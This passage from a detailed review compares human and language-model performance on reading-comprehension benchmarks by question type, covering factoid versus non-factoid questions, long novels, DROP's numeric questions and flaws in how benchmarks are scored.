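| No special training | All 482 | 95.9% | 87.2% | 8.7 |
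| No special training | 340 unanimous | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 |
| Trained by experts | All 464 | 92.8% | 80.6% | 12.2 |
| Trained by experts | 271 unanimous | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 |

Removing the questions that people disagreed about narrowed the gap between people and the model on untrained writers' questions, because the removed questions had been especially hard for the model, but widened it on trained writers' questions. Comparisons of the gap across question types could also change if some types had a larger share of ambiguous questions than others.

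### Which types were easy and which were hard

To compare types, Sugawara and colleagues calculated the gap between human and model accuracy on each high-agreement question. They called a question easy if the gap was at most 20 points and hard if it was at least 40, and left out the rest. If all three voters answered correctly, a question was easy when at least seven of the eight models were right and hard when four or fewer were. There were 1,970 easy questions and 547 hard ones.

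"Hard" questions are those on which models did much worse than people. A question that people and models all get wrong counts as "easy" because the gap between them is zero.

Of the 980 questions with comprehension types, 676 were easy and 172 were hard. Numeric, spatial/temporal and logical questions made up a larger share of the hard group than of the easy group under both ordinary and adversarial collection. The separate results matter because adversarial writers produced more questions of these types and more hard questions, which alone might create the same pattern in pooled data.

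Of the 980 questions in the sample, only about 75 are numeric, 54 spatial/temporal and 55 logical, according to the type shares that Sugawara and colleagues report. Only around 20 of each came from ordinary collection. The paper shows how the types are distributed over the easy and hard groups in a chart without printed percentages, and gives no significance test for the difference. This evidence supports the claim that these types were harder for the models, but not an estimate of how much harder.

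In a footnote, Sugawara and colleagues report that no question type was significantly harder than the others when they measured difficulty by people's accuracy instead of by the gap between people and models. If people found numeric questions as easy as factoid ones, the larger gap must come from the models doing worse. These three types would then separate people from machines rather than being hard for everyone.

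But this test could easily have missed a real difference. The sample contained only high-agreement questions, on which the majority of voters was wrong about 7% of the time. At that rate, the majority would have missed about four of the 55 logical questions. Even if logical questions were twice as hard for people as the others, the difference would be hard to detect from so few errors. And if some logical questions had confused people badly, the selection would probably have removed them. The footnote therefore doesn't show that all types are equally easy for people, only that they had no dramatic trouble with any type among questions that two people had already answered correctly.

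### Question words, length and readability

When the two collection methods were pooled, "how many" and "which of the following" were more common in hard questions. Sugawara and colleagues attribute this largely to adversarial collection. Writers in adversarial collection could easily learn that UnifiedQA often got number questions wrong, and they also tended to fall back on generic questions that would suit any passage. Writers in ordinary collection asked more "why" and "how" questions that turned out to be easy.

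Generic wording may not in itself make a question hard. The earlier study by Nangia and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two. Generic questions made up 15% of the set that was hardest for models and 3% of the easiest, but 10% of a fairly easy set and only 4% of a harder one. The researchers suspected that difficulty depended more on how subtle the answer options were.

The length of the passage had a correlation of 0.01 with the gap, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The passages were a few hundred words long, so the result may not hold for whole books. Measures of how predictable the words and grammar were, and of how common the words were, also had correlations close to zero.

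Readability had a small effect in an unexpected direction. The researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The correlation between a passage's grade level and the gap was −0.08, so the gap was very slightly smaller on harder texts. With thousands of questions, this is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gap. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that people made more mistakes on complex passages, but their figures support this only weakly, since the correlation between grade level and people's accuracy was −0.06. People's accuracy correlated more strongly with the time they took (−0.16), as they spent slightly longer on questions they tended to get wrong.

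Longer or more complicated passages did little to widen the gap between people and models, but some types of question apparently did widen it.

### Hiding the passage or the question

A model might do well on a type without reading the passage, or even the question. To check for this, Sugawara and colleagues hid parts of each item from the largest version of DeBERTa. The table shows its accuracy on high-agreement questions, where random guessing would average 25%.

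| What the model saw | Ordinary collection | Adversarial collection |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Passage and options | 74.6% | 54.0% |
| Question and options | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Options only | 34.7% | 30.6% |

Without the passage, accuracy fell by 46 points on ordinary questions and 35 on adversarial ones. Training a smaller DeBERTa on the incomplete items raised its scores by at most about 5 points, so the options contained few patterns it could learn to exploit. The researchers conclude that the questions have no severe flaws of this kind. Still, 45% accuracy without the passage is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so general knowledge or the wording of the options was sometimes enough to find the answer.

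More surprisingly, DeBERTa chose the right answer to three-quarters of the ordinary questions without being given the questions themselves. This is possible because many options are complete statements. In the item about when it started to rain, each option is a statement that the rain started at a certain point in the story, so a model can look for the statement that best fits the passage. The question "Which of the following is true?" adds nothing to that task.

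This complicates any comparison of types. Annotators label a question by what it seems to require, but a model that ignores the question may treat every type in much the same way, by checking four statements against a passage. The paper reports these tests by source and collection method, not by comprehension type, so they don't show whether numeric, spatial/temporal and logical questions were harder because this strategy worked less well on them.

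### Why duration was easy in one experiment

Event duration was among the question types BERT answered best in QuAIL. In a 2022 experiment, spatial/temporal questions, a type that includes duration, were more common among the hard questions. The two experiments asked about time in different ways, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

QuAIL's duration questions ask how long something probably took when the text doesn't say. One about the ferry passage might be "How long did Dara probably wait for the next ferry?", with the options "a few seconds", "an hour or so" and "a year". Someone who had never seen the passage would choose an hour. By contrast, "How long did the crossing take?" requires subtraction, which a model might be unable to do even if it knows how long things usually take.

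Text Machine Lab offers a similar explanation for BERT's success. People tend to mention a few typical durations, so five minutes comes up more often than four or six, and some words go together, such as "life" and "years". BERT had also trained on QuAIL's duration questions, while the models of 2022 had trained only on a different dataset. Rogers and colleagues point out that a model trained on QuAIL could learn that duration questions nearly always have an answer, and so ignore "not enough information". The volunteers had no such training, and some of their disagreement with the answer key may have come from choosing that option when the text gave no duration.

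The measure of difficulty also differs. BERT's 61–64% on duration questions was high only compared with its scores on other types, and people agreed unusually little on these questions. By the rough conversion from alpha, BERT would have scored higher than people. That would put duration in the easy group from 2022, but it wouldn't show that BERT understood time.

QuAIL's questions about temporal order match the 2022 type better, because their answers depend on events in the text. BERT scored close to its average on them, but after the linguist's rewriting its score dropped to the level of guessing. That drop fits the 2022 result, although TriAN's score on the same questions rose by 6 points, to 51%.

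The explanation based on typical durations would be easy to test by hiding the text, as the 2022 experiment did, and scoring only QuAIL's duration questions. If BERT still got about 60% right, its score would reflect information about how long things usually take. A drop to about 25% would mean BERT had been using the story.

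## Factoid, non-factoid and whole-passage questions

Factoid questions require the least work from a reader, who only has to find one statement. A non-factoid question, such as "Why did Dara miss the ferry?", requires the reader to connect two events, or to supply the cause from general knowledge if the passage leaves it out. A gestalt/attitude question, such as "What would be the best title for this passage?", requires the reader to decide what matters in the whole text, because no single sentence gives the answer.

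Factuality questions fall between these types. A reader asked "Which of the following is true?" can stop at the first option that the passage confirms. "Which of the following is not mentioned?" requires checking every option, to find three in the passage and make sure that the fourth is absent. Each check is like a small factoid question. A reader who judges each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will judge all four correctly only 81% of the time. Guessing when the judgments don't single out one option raises the score to about 89%. A reader could therefore score six points lower on these questions than on single checks without finding the passage any harder to understand.

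### How models passed people on SQuAD

On SQuAD's test questions, the first model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built had an F1 of 51.0%, against 86.8% for people. The model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and lost most of its marks by choosing the wrong words within it. Some of these losses were unavoidable, because the model could only choose phrases that a grammar program had identified as complete units. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set (questions set aside for testing during the work) were such phrases, so even perfect choices would have left the model below the 80.3% exact match that people reached on the same questions.

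The model's score also fell as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the sentence with the answer, while people's scores stayed level. To measure the difference, Rajpurkar and colleagues took a word that appeared in both and traced the grammatical links from it to the question word in the question, and from it to the answer in the sentence. They then counted the links they had to add or remove to make the two paths match. The count is zero for "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and a sentence saying that students thronged there to hear him.

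Within months, a neural network by Wang and Jiang reached an F1 of 70.3% on a slightly revised version of the dataset, which more than halved the gap. In 2022, Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues wrote in *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy* that models such as ALBERT, published in 2020, exceeded human performance on factoid datasets like SQuAD.

The baseline that these models passed measured only how consistently hurried workers highlighted the same words. It was also not very stable, since the same procedure gave people an F1 of 90.5% on the development set and 86.8% on the test set. A model scoring 88% on both would have beaten people only on the test set. Passing the baseline also didn't show how well models could explain a cause or summarize a text, because SQuAD hardly tests those skills.

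### Six kinds of non-factoid question

Bolotova and colleagues divided non-factoid questions into six categories by the kind of answer the asker expects. They used questions people ask online, which come without a passage.

To see which categories were hardest, the researchers had twelve participants write four questions in each category, plus four factoid questions. For each question, another participant looked up the answer and wrote it in their own words, and the researchers took a second answer from Google's search results. The participant who wrote the question then rated both answers from 0 (not useful) to 4 (very useful), without knowing where they came from.

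| Category | Expected answer | Google's answer | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid, for comparison | A name, word or short phrase | 3.02 | 2.69 |
| Evidence-based | A factual description or definition | 2.71 | 2.29 |
| Instruction | Steps to follow | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Comparison | Differences and similarities | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| Reason | A list of reasons with evidence | 2.15 | 2.69 |
| Experience | Advice drawn from personal experience | 1.96 | 2.42 |
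| Debate | Arguments for and against | 1.62 | 2.29 |

Google did better than people on questions whose answer was a fact and worse on questions whose answer was a reason or an opinion. With 48 questions per category, only the difference for debate questions was statistically significant. The figures are also for a 2022 search engine, not a current language model.

Reading tests use only some of these categories. A passage can contain reasons, steps, definitions and comparisons, but a request for a restaurant recommendation makes little sense as a test of reading. Questions about a character's attitude, which Sugawara and colleagues count as non-factoid, have no category of their own here.

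When online workers sorted 1,000 questions into the categories, their agreement had a kappa of 0.54. An earlier attempt with an older scheme went much worse, and the study's coordinators still disagreed after several rounds of discussion. That scheme, much like Lehnert's, separates questions about causes from questions about consequences. Workers who grouped questions without being given any categories hardly agreed at all (kappa 0.05).

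### Why-questions about stories

Some why-questions require little more than locating the relevant sentences. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, give the example "Why is public transportation good for the environment?" The passage says that public transportation is good for the environment, that sharing a vehicle means fewer cars, and that fewer cars make less pollution, so the reader only has to link these sentences. Another of their passages says that white pizza has no tomato sauce, and the question asks for a possible reason for its name. To answer, the reader has to know that tomato sauce is red. Two of the researchers classified 192 questions from a school reading test by the inference they required, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.83.

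*TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 30,519 why-questions about five-sentence stories. A program wrote the questions by rearranging sentences from the stories, turning "Cam ordered a pizza and took it home" into "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Three online workers answered each question in free text and noted whether the answer was stated in the story, which makes it possible to compare scores on questions with stated and unstated answers. For 28.8% of the questions, at least two of the three workers said the answer was not stated. For example, Cam's story gives no reason for ordering the pizza, and one worker answered that Cam was hungry.

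Other workers rated the validity of answers to 464 of the questions and accepted about 95% of those written by people. Two language models of the time, T5 and UnifiedQA, did much worse, especially when the story did not state the reason.

The reason seems to be that T5 had learned to answer "why" questions by finding a sentence in the story. It had trained on questions whose answers were mostly in the story, and in 59% of its own answers, more than nine-tenths of the words came from the story, compared with 35% of people's answers. This approach works for a question about an event near the end of a story, but not for one about the first event, because nothing earlier in the story could explain it. BERT's fairly good score on causality questions in QuAIL fits this account, since the answer options there supplied the explanations.

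Newer models may also draw fewer unstated conclusions than people do, though the evidence is thin. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2024 list what 30 short texts implied. People agreed with most of the items but added many more. The task was open-ended, so the models might still have answered questions about the missing items correctly.

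### How the scoring method changes the gap

Word overlap can rank a wrong explanation above a correct one. Suppose the reference answer to the question about Dara is "the bus is late". The correct answer "her bus did not arrive on time" has an F1 of 0.20, while the wrong answer "the ferry is late" has an F1 of 0.67.

People's answers to the same why-question differ a great deal. In *TellMeWhy*, the three answers to a question shared only 26% of their words on average. Lal and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of the models' answers and found weak correlations at best. Word-overlap scores did worst. Automatic scoring can be even less reliable for longer answers. Bolotova and colleagues decided against using ROUGE, another overlap measure, on a dataset of long explanations because answers picked at random had scored higher than the reference answers.

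This also affects comparisons between question types. T5's BLEU score was 24.5 on all of *TellMeWhy*'s test questions and 16.3 on those whose answers the story did not state. People probably vary their wording more when they can't borrow it from the story, so BLEU would fall somewhat even if T5's answers were equally good. The human ratings also fell, so T5 did worse on these questions, but we can't tell how much worse from the drop in BLEU.

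A common alternative is to have a language model mark the answers. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), linguists and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and two models marked the responses using the same rubric as human assessors. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark short answers about whole novels. On a sample of 800 answers, GPT-4's marks agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.89).

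The NovelQA questions also come in a multiple-choice version, so they show how much the gap depends on the format.

| Format | People | GPT-4 | Gap | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 90% | 46.9% | 43 | 53.7% | 36 |
| Multiple choice | 97% | 71.8% | 25 | 71.1% | 26 |

The gap between GPT-4 and people is 18 points smaller when the answer options are visible. Lucky guesses explain about half of this. If all wrong answers are failed random guesses, removing the lucky ones lowers GPT-4's score from 71.8% to about 62% and people's from 97% to 96%, which widens the gap from 25 points to 34. The other half may come from options that prompt recall or are easy to rule out. Claude scores well above GPT-4 in free text but slightly below it in multiple choice.

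The human scores are rough. They come from 100 questions about five novels, while the models answered all 2,305 questions about 89 novels. The readers had studied the books beforehand, and they answered the multiple-choice version after the free-text one, so they had already thought about each question.

### Marking the evidence

A correct answer does not show how the reader found it, so *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the sentences that supported their answers. It also added three tasks that depend on the whole document. The averages below cover four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B.

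| Level | What the model has to produce | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | The one sentence that supports the answer | 93.6% |
| Inferring | All the sentences that support the answer | 37.4% |
| Interpreting: connecting | The right sentence for each gap in a document | 46.2% |
| Interpreting: organizing | The right position for each subheading | 32.4% |
| Interpreting: selecting | The document's key sentences | 14.5% |

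At the first two levels, accuracy depends only on the supporting sentences, not the answer. Marking is all or nothing, so one missing or extra sentence makes the whole item wrong. This lowers scores most on tasks with many parts. In one of the connecting tasks, the model had to fill five gaps in the introduction to a scientific paper, and average accuracy was 33%. A model that fills each gap correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get that score.

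The list of correct sentences is open to question. For the inferring questions from RACE, GPT-4o-mini and a program that measured similarity of meaning chose the supporting sentences. For scientific papers, the "key sentences" of an introduction were those most similar to sentences in the abstract. A model could pick a sensible set of key sentences and still score zero. When three people checked a sample of items from every dataset, all three accepted 81% of them.

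The models answered correctly but chose the wrong supporting sentences for 12.8% to 22.5% of the inferring questions, depending on the model, compared with 2.3% to 4.8% of the locating questions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, but some of the models may instead have used good evidence that was not on the list. Strict marking cannot explain the whole drop from locating to inferring, however. Average answer accuracy on inferring questions was at most 56%, even if we assume that every answer with the right sentences was correct and add the right answers with the wrong sentences. The models also gave better answers when the researchers supplied the supporting sentences, so part of their difficulty was finding them.

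The choice of questions made the test harder than usual. To stop models answering from memory, the researchers discarded over 90% of the candidate questions. Where the answer was a span of text, they asked Llama and GPT-4o, without the document, whether the correct answer was right, and kept the question only if both said no. Many of the remaining questions therefore have answers that two of the four tested models had rejected without the document. The main results also lack human scores, so the 37.4% accuracy is low but doesn't measure the gap between people and machines.

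### Whole novels

Most reading passages are short enough for a model to process easily. The books in NovelQA average more than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so finding the relevant lines is much harder. Wang and colleagues labelled each question by its subject and by where the evidence lies. *Storyline Trees* (2026) describes multi-hop questions as combining passages from different parts of a novel, and detail questions as asking about minor information in a small stretch of text. The table shows GPT-4's free-text accuracy for five of the seven subjects.

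| Subject | Single-hop | Detail | Multi-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 69.3% | 61.7% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
| Character | 66.1% | 52.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Setting | 57.2% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Relation | 21.4% | 37.5% | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| Meaning | 56.6% | 12.9% | 61.8% | 32.4% |

Meaning questions, which cover symbols, metaphors and implications, come closest to gestalt/attitude questions. Wang and colleagues take the low score of 32.4% as a sign that models have trouble with abstract ideas, but the breakdown by question type suggests otherwise. GPT-4 got 61.8% of the multi-hop meaning questions right, its best multi-hop result on any subject, and only the detail questions pulled the average down. Claude 2.1 shows the same pattern, with 64.3% on multi-hop questions and 12.4% on details. The meaning category also includes paraphrased sentences, so many of the detail questions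 may test the very hard task of finding one sentence in a novel from a description of it, rather than interpretation.

GPT-4 also could not process more than 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the ends of longer novels, which removed some of the evidence. The paper gives no human scores by question type, so it doesn't show whether people also found the detail questions hardest.

The newest NovelQA results come from systems that search a novel for relevant extracts and pass only those to a language model, so they do not show what today's best models can do with a whole book. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested two such systems on the multiple-choice questions. One searched by way of chapter summaries and scored 55.7%. The other searched the text directly and scored 56.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The chapter-based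 system gave the model about 1,500 tokens, less than 1% of a typical novel, so a wrong answer may only mean that the search missed the relevant passage.

Finding the evidence also seems to be the difficulty for a stronger model. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions that required combining information from different parts of a story. It got all 176 right when given only the chapters with the evidence, but missed 18 when given extracts chosen by a search system. Giving it every earlier chapter ensured that the evidence was there, but did not significantly improve on the extracts. The model could evidently do the reasoning once it had the right chapters, but could not reliably pick them out of a long text.

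Two years earlier, models had done far worse on whole books. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) paired true claims about 67 recent novels with false ones that differed only slightly. Readers of the books found the claims easy to tell apart, but the best model, GPT-4o, got only 55.8% of the pairs right. On average, models did much better when a single sentence from the book was enough to tell which claim was true.

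People do not always outperform machines at judging a text as a whole. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), people and a language model read a text and chose which of three questions it had been written to answer. People were right 60% of the time and the model 76%. The task requires working out the text's main point, but there are only three options, and the text may fit a wrong one almost as well as the right one.

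### School reading tests

School tests offer a better human baseline than a few paid workers, because large numbers of students have taken them. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 open models 252 reading questions from a national assessment of American students and 504 from Cambridge tests for learners of English. They presented each question four times with the options in different positions and averaged the probabilities each model gave to each option, because models can favour a particular letter.

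The larger models usually chose the right answer, but the questions they were least sure of were often not the ones that students found hard. The researchers compared the share of students who answered each question correctly with the probability a model gave the correct option. The correlation was highest on the easiest Cambridge level, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models.

The models were also poor at predicting which wrong options students would choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and splits the rest equally among the wrong options. Even after the researchers had adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' answers as closely as possible, only a few very large models matched the students' choices significantly better than this rule, and only on the easiest Cambridge level.

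The results are not broken down by question type, so they cannot show whether the mismatch is larger for inference questions than for locating questions. But given the mismatch, equal accuracy on a type doesn't establish that students and a model miss the same questions. If both score 80% on questions about an author's attitude, the students may be choosing a tempting wrong option on some questions while the model fails on others.

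## Numeric questions

A reader's mistake is easier to locate on a numeric question than on one about a theme or an attitude, because the reader has to answer in steps: find the right quantities, choose an operation, carry it out, and state the result in the required form. Sugawara and colleagues found that numeric questions were more common among those that were hard for models in 2022, but accuracy on whole questions does not show which step failed.

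*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that requires all four steps. One passage describes a painting that sold for $16.3 million, against a high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many dollars above that estimate the painting sold for.

1. The reader finds the sale price and the estimate.
2. "How many more" calls for subtraction.
3. The difference is 4.3 million.
4. The question asks for dollars, so the answer is 4,300,000.

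BiDAF, a reading program of the time, answered "$16.3 million", which was one of the two quantities, but did no calculation with it. A reader who answered "4.3" would have scored zero despite getting the first three steps right.

The table works through an example of each main operation. The shares come from 350 questions that Dua and colleagues sorted by hand.

| Operation | Share | Question | Working | Answer |
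|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far above the estimate did the painting sell? | 16.3 million − 12 million | 4,300,000 |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona? | He went to Castile in 1517 and Barcelona in 1518 | Castile |
| Counting | 16.5% | How many ethnicities had less than 10000 people? | Turks 8,595, Bosniaks 7,585, Vlachs 2,557 | 3 |
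| Sorting | 11.7% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | Kasay kicked three and Prater one | John Kasay |

The kicker question requires counting before sorting, and the question about Charles is as much about time as about numbers. The shares of all the categories add up to 126% because a question could have several labels. About a fifth of the questions ask the reader to select something, such as which of two people was a professor. These may involve no quantity, so a DROP score is not purely a score on numeric questions.

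### Building the dataset

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that told a story and had many numbers. History articles and summaries of American football games suited them best. Paid online workers saw five passages at a time and wrote at least 12 questions about them, which produced 96,567 questions on about 7,000 passages. Answering a question in the hand-sorted sample required an average of 2.18 separate pieces of the passage.

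Workers wrote the questions in DROP adversarially, and could submit one only if BiDAF, running in the background, got it wrong. BiDAF could only copy words from the passage, so asking for a number that wasn't in the passage was a reliable way to beat it. Two-thirds of the answers in DROP's training set are numbers. Programs similar to BiDAF score low on DROP partly because of how the workers wrote the questions.

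DROP uses a stricter version of F1 that gives an answer zero if its numbers don't match those in the reference, even if other words do.

### The first scores

People reached an F1 of 96.4% on the test set. The best existing system, BERT, reached 32.7%, and NAQANet, a new model that Dua and colleagues built for the task, reached 47.0%. The abstract in the conference proceedings has different figures (55,000 questions, and 51% for NAQANet).

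The human baseline is demanding because Dua and colleagues answered the 560 questions themselves, knowing what form of answer the dataset expected. Agreement among the online workers had a kappa of 0.74 overall and 0.81 for numbers. Since people rarely agree on an open answer by chance, two workers probably gave matching answers only about three-quarters of the time.

The table below breaks the models' F1 down by type of answer, on the development set.

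| Answer | Share of questions | BERT | NAQANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| One span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 64.6 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 35.5 |
| All | 100% | 33.4 | 49.2 |

BERT did better than NAQANet on everything except numbers, which account for about four-fifths of the points BERT lost. The human score covers all types together, but even if people lost all 3.6 of their missed points on numeric answers, they would have scored about 94% on them. The gap between people and machines on numbers was therefore roughly 50 points or more for NAQANet and 79 or more for BERT.

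### Why copying fails

BERT answered a question by choosing a start and an end point in the passage and copying the text between them. If a passage says that 25 of a commander's 150 men were sick, a model that works this way can't give the number who were well, however well it reads the passage, because "125" isn't in the text.

For 45% of the training questions, no span of the passage was a correct answer. If the test questions were similar, a system that copied the right span whenever there was one would have answered only about 55% of them exactly.

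The limit on copying doesn't explain all of BERT's trouble with numbers. Numbers make up 66% of the training answers, so even if all of the 45% had numeric answers, nearly a third of the numeric answers must have appeared in the passage. BERT got only 14.5% of numeric answers exactly right. Some of the training answers probably appeared in the passage by accident, as when the answer to a counting question is 3 and the passage mentions a 3-yard run. Dua and colleagues trained BERT to treat the first match in the passage as the correct span, so it may have learned from such accidents.

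### Adding arithmetic

NAQANet could answer with a span of the passage, a span of the question, a count from 0 to 9, or a sum. To produce a sum, it gave each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and ordinary software then did the addition. In the example of the sick men, the correct choice is plus for 150, minus for 25 and zero for every other number.

The underlying model, which could only copy from the passage, had an F1 of 28.4% on the test set. Adding only the counts raised this to 32.8%, and adding only the sums raised it to 43.0%. Adding only the ability to copy from the question made no difference.

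Software did the adding and subtracting for NAQANet, so its arithmetic errors came from finding the wrong quantities or choosing the wrong operations. One passage says that the Battle of Vienna in 1683 marked the start of a 15-year war, and the question asks when the war ended. The answer is 1698, but NAQANet gave 1668, apparently because it found the right numbers but subtracted instead of adding. In a sample of 100 of its errors, 51% involved arithmetic.

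NAQANet answered counting questions by choosing a digit, much as it would choose an option in a multiple-choice test, rather than going through the items one by one. For the question about ethnic groups in the table above, it answered 2 instead of 3.

Specialised models then improved quickly. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) describes a model that predicts each type of answer with a separate method. *Question Answering on DROP Test*, an archived leaderboard, lists that model at 79.9% and a version of BERT with a calculator at 81.8%, both from 2019. By September 2020 a model called QDGAT had reached 88.4%, which cut the gap between people and machines from 49 points to 8.

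General language models removed the limit in another way. They compose an answer piece by piece instead of marking a span, so they can produce any number, and they can write out their reasoning first. For the kicker question, a model can list each field goal beside the kicker's name, count the entries and compare the totals, writing down each result as it goes. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 80.9% after seeing three examples, still below QDGAT, a model built for this kind of question.

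### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the highest score among recent laboratory reports, 92.2% for R1, a model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly, scored 91.6%, so long reasoning added little here. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the newest scores, with the best base model reaching 88.7% after one example. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason at length, so this score probably understates what the finished model can do.

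Taken literally, these figures show a gap of about 4 points between people and the best model. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a table of the company's own test results, lists 90.2% for o1 and 89.8% for o3 at its highest effort. OpenAI describes DROP as saturated for its newer models, meaning the test no longer separates them. It stopped updating the table in July 2025.

Scores below 90% are hard to interpret because they no longer correspond to mathematical ability. The next table adds results from *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which compares a Chinese model with its competitors. Both sources' mathematics scores are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

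| Model | Tested by | DROP F1 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 82.2 | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 79.4 | 82.1% |
| o4-mini, high effort | OpenAI | 78.1 | 98.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | 66.9 | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | 45.0 | 98.4% |

In OpenAI's results, the weakest of the three models at mathematics has the highest DROP score. GPT-4.1 also scores 12 points lower in one table than in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash solves 98% of a set of competition problems, so it is unlikely to fail at subtracting one football score from another. The fourth step, stating the answer in the expected form, is a likelier explanation for these results than poor arithmetic. If the reference is "23" and a model writes "23 yards", its F1 is 0.67, and a full sentence would score even lower.

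### Faults in the scoring and the questions

The scoring software has caused worse problems than this. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, reports in *Open LLM Leaderboard* that most models scored below 10 out of 100 when it added DROP to its rankings. The software converted a reference answer of "10" to "10.0", but left a model's "10" unchanged if a line break followed it, so the two didn't match. It also ended each answer at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12. None of the five models that the company examined closely got any decimal answer right. Better models often lost points because they wrote another question after their answer, and the software counted the extra words against them. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard because correcting the results would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples.

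Many of the questions are faulty too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 DROP questions to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They discarded 41 as badly written, corrected the reference answers for six others, and listed acceptable alternatives such as "one" for "1". On the original questions, 77% of the models' errors came from faults in the dataset. GPT-4o had checked whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, so this figure already allows for differences in form.

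On the remaining 209 questions, o1 at high effort made no errors. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o made three (98.6% accuracy), although its F1 in OpenAI's table is only 81.5%. Most of the points GPT-4o appears to lose on DROP are therefore weak evidence of how well it reads or calculates.

The cleaning may have raised the models' scores somewhat, because Vendrow and colleagues looked for faults only in questions that a model had got wrong, and they may have discarded some that were hard but not faulty. o1 made no errors on 209 questions, but its true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%. People's score of 96.4% comes from the uncleaned dataset, so it can't be compared directly with these results. Still, the 4-point gap in the published scores is poor evidence that people are better at numeric questions, since faulty questions and scoring could easily explain it.

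Some genuine errors remained, and not all of them were in the calculation. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then "rounded up" to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. This was a school mathematics problem, but a question about a passage could lead to the same error.

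### Changing the numbers

Researchers can also look for weaknesses by changing the numbers in a problem. In *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 97.5% to 92.5%. GPT-4o started at the same level and fell by 15 points, while DeepSeek-V3 did not fall. The paper describes the replacements as new values in one place and as symbols in another, and symbols would make the test harder. The percentages would also fit a test of only 40 problems, in which case Qwen's drop amounts to two answers.

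*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant text to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from a 2025 mathematics competition. For most models, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the amount of added text, and fell further when that text contained numbers. This suggests that the models had trouble with the first step, choosing which numbers to use.

Both studies used mathematics problems rather than reading passages, and tested models no newer than 2025. The drops in accuracy are for models only. People might also lose accuracy on the altered problems, so the results do not measure a gap between humans and machines.

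Unless researchers also test the original questions, a low score on edited ones might reflect the choice of questions rather than the edits. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) used a sample of DROP questions for which people had already written edited versions. Models did notably worse on the original questions in this sample than they usually do on DROP. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 83.1% on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions.

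A fair test based on the ferry passage would ask people and models "How long did the crossing take?" about three versions: the original, with an arrival time of 11:05; one with the arrival time changed to 11:50; and one that keeps 11:05 but adds that the ferry holds 940 passengers. A reader who answers 85 minutes for the original but not for the version with passengers has probably been distracted by the extra number. A reader who answers 85 minutes for all three has missed the new arrival time. Only a reader who picks out 9:40 and 11:50 but doesn't get 130 minutes has shown a problem with arithmetic.

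## Temporal and spatial questions

A reader has to place two events on a timeline before subtracting 9:40 from 11:05. Spatial questions need a similar step, because the text describes an arrangement in pieces, such as "the port lies south of the island" and "the hotel is east of the port", and the reader has to fit them together. This similarity is the best argument for the single label "spatial/temporal" in the 2022 list, which covers both the rain question and a question about which side of an island a port is on. The evidence favours two labels, though less decisively than the raw scores suggest.

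### Three relations and nine

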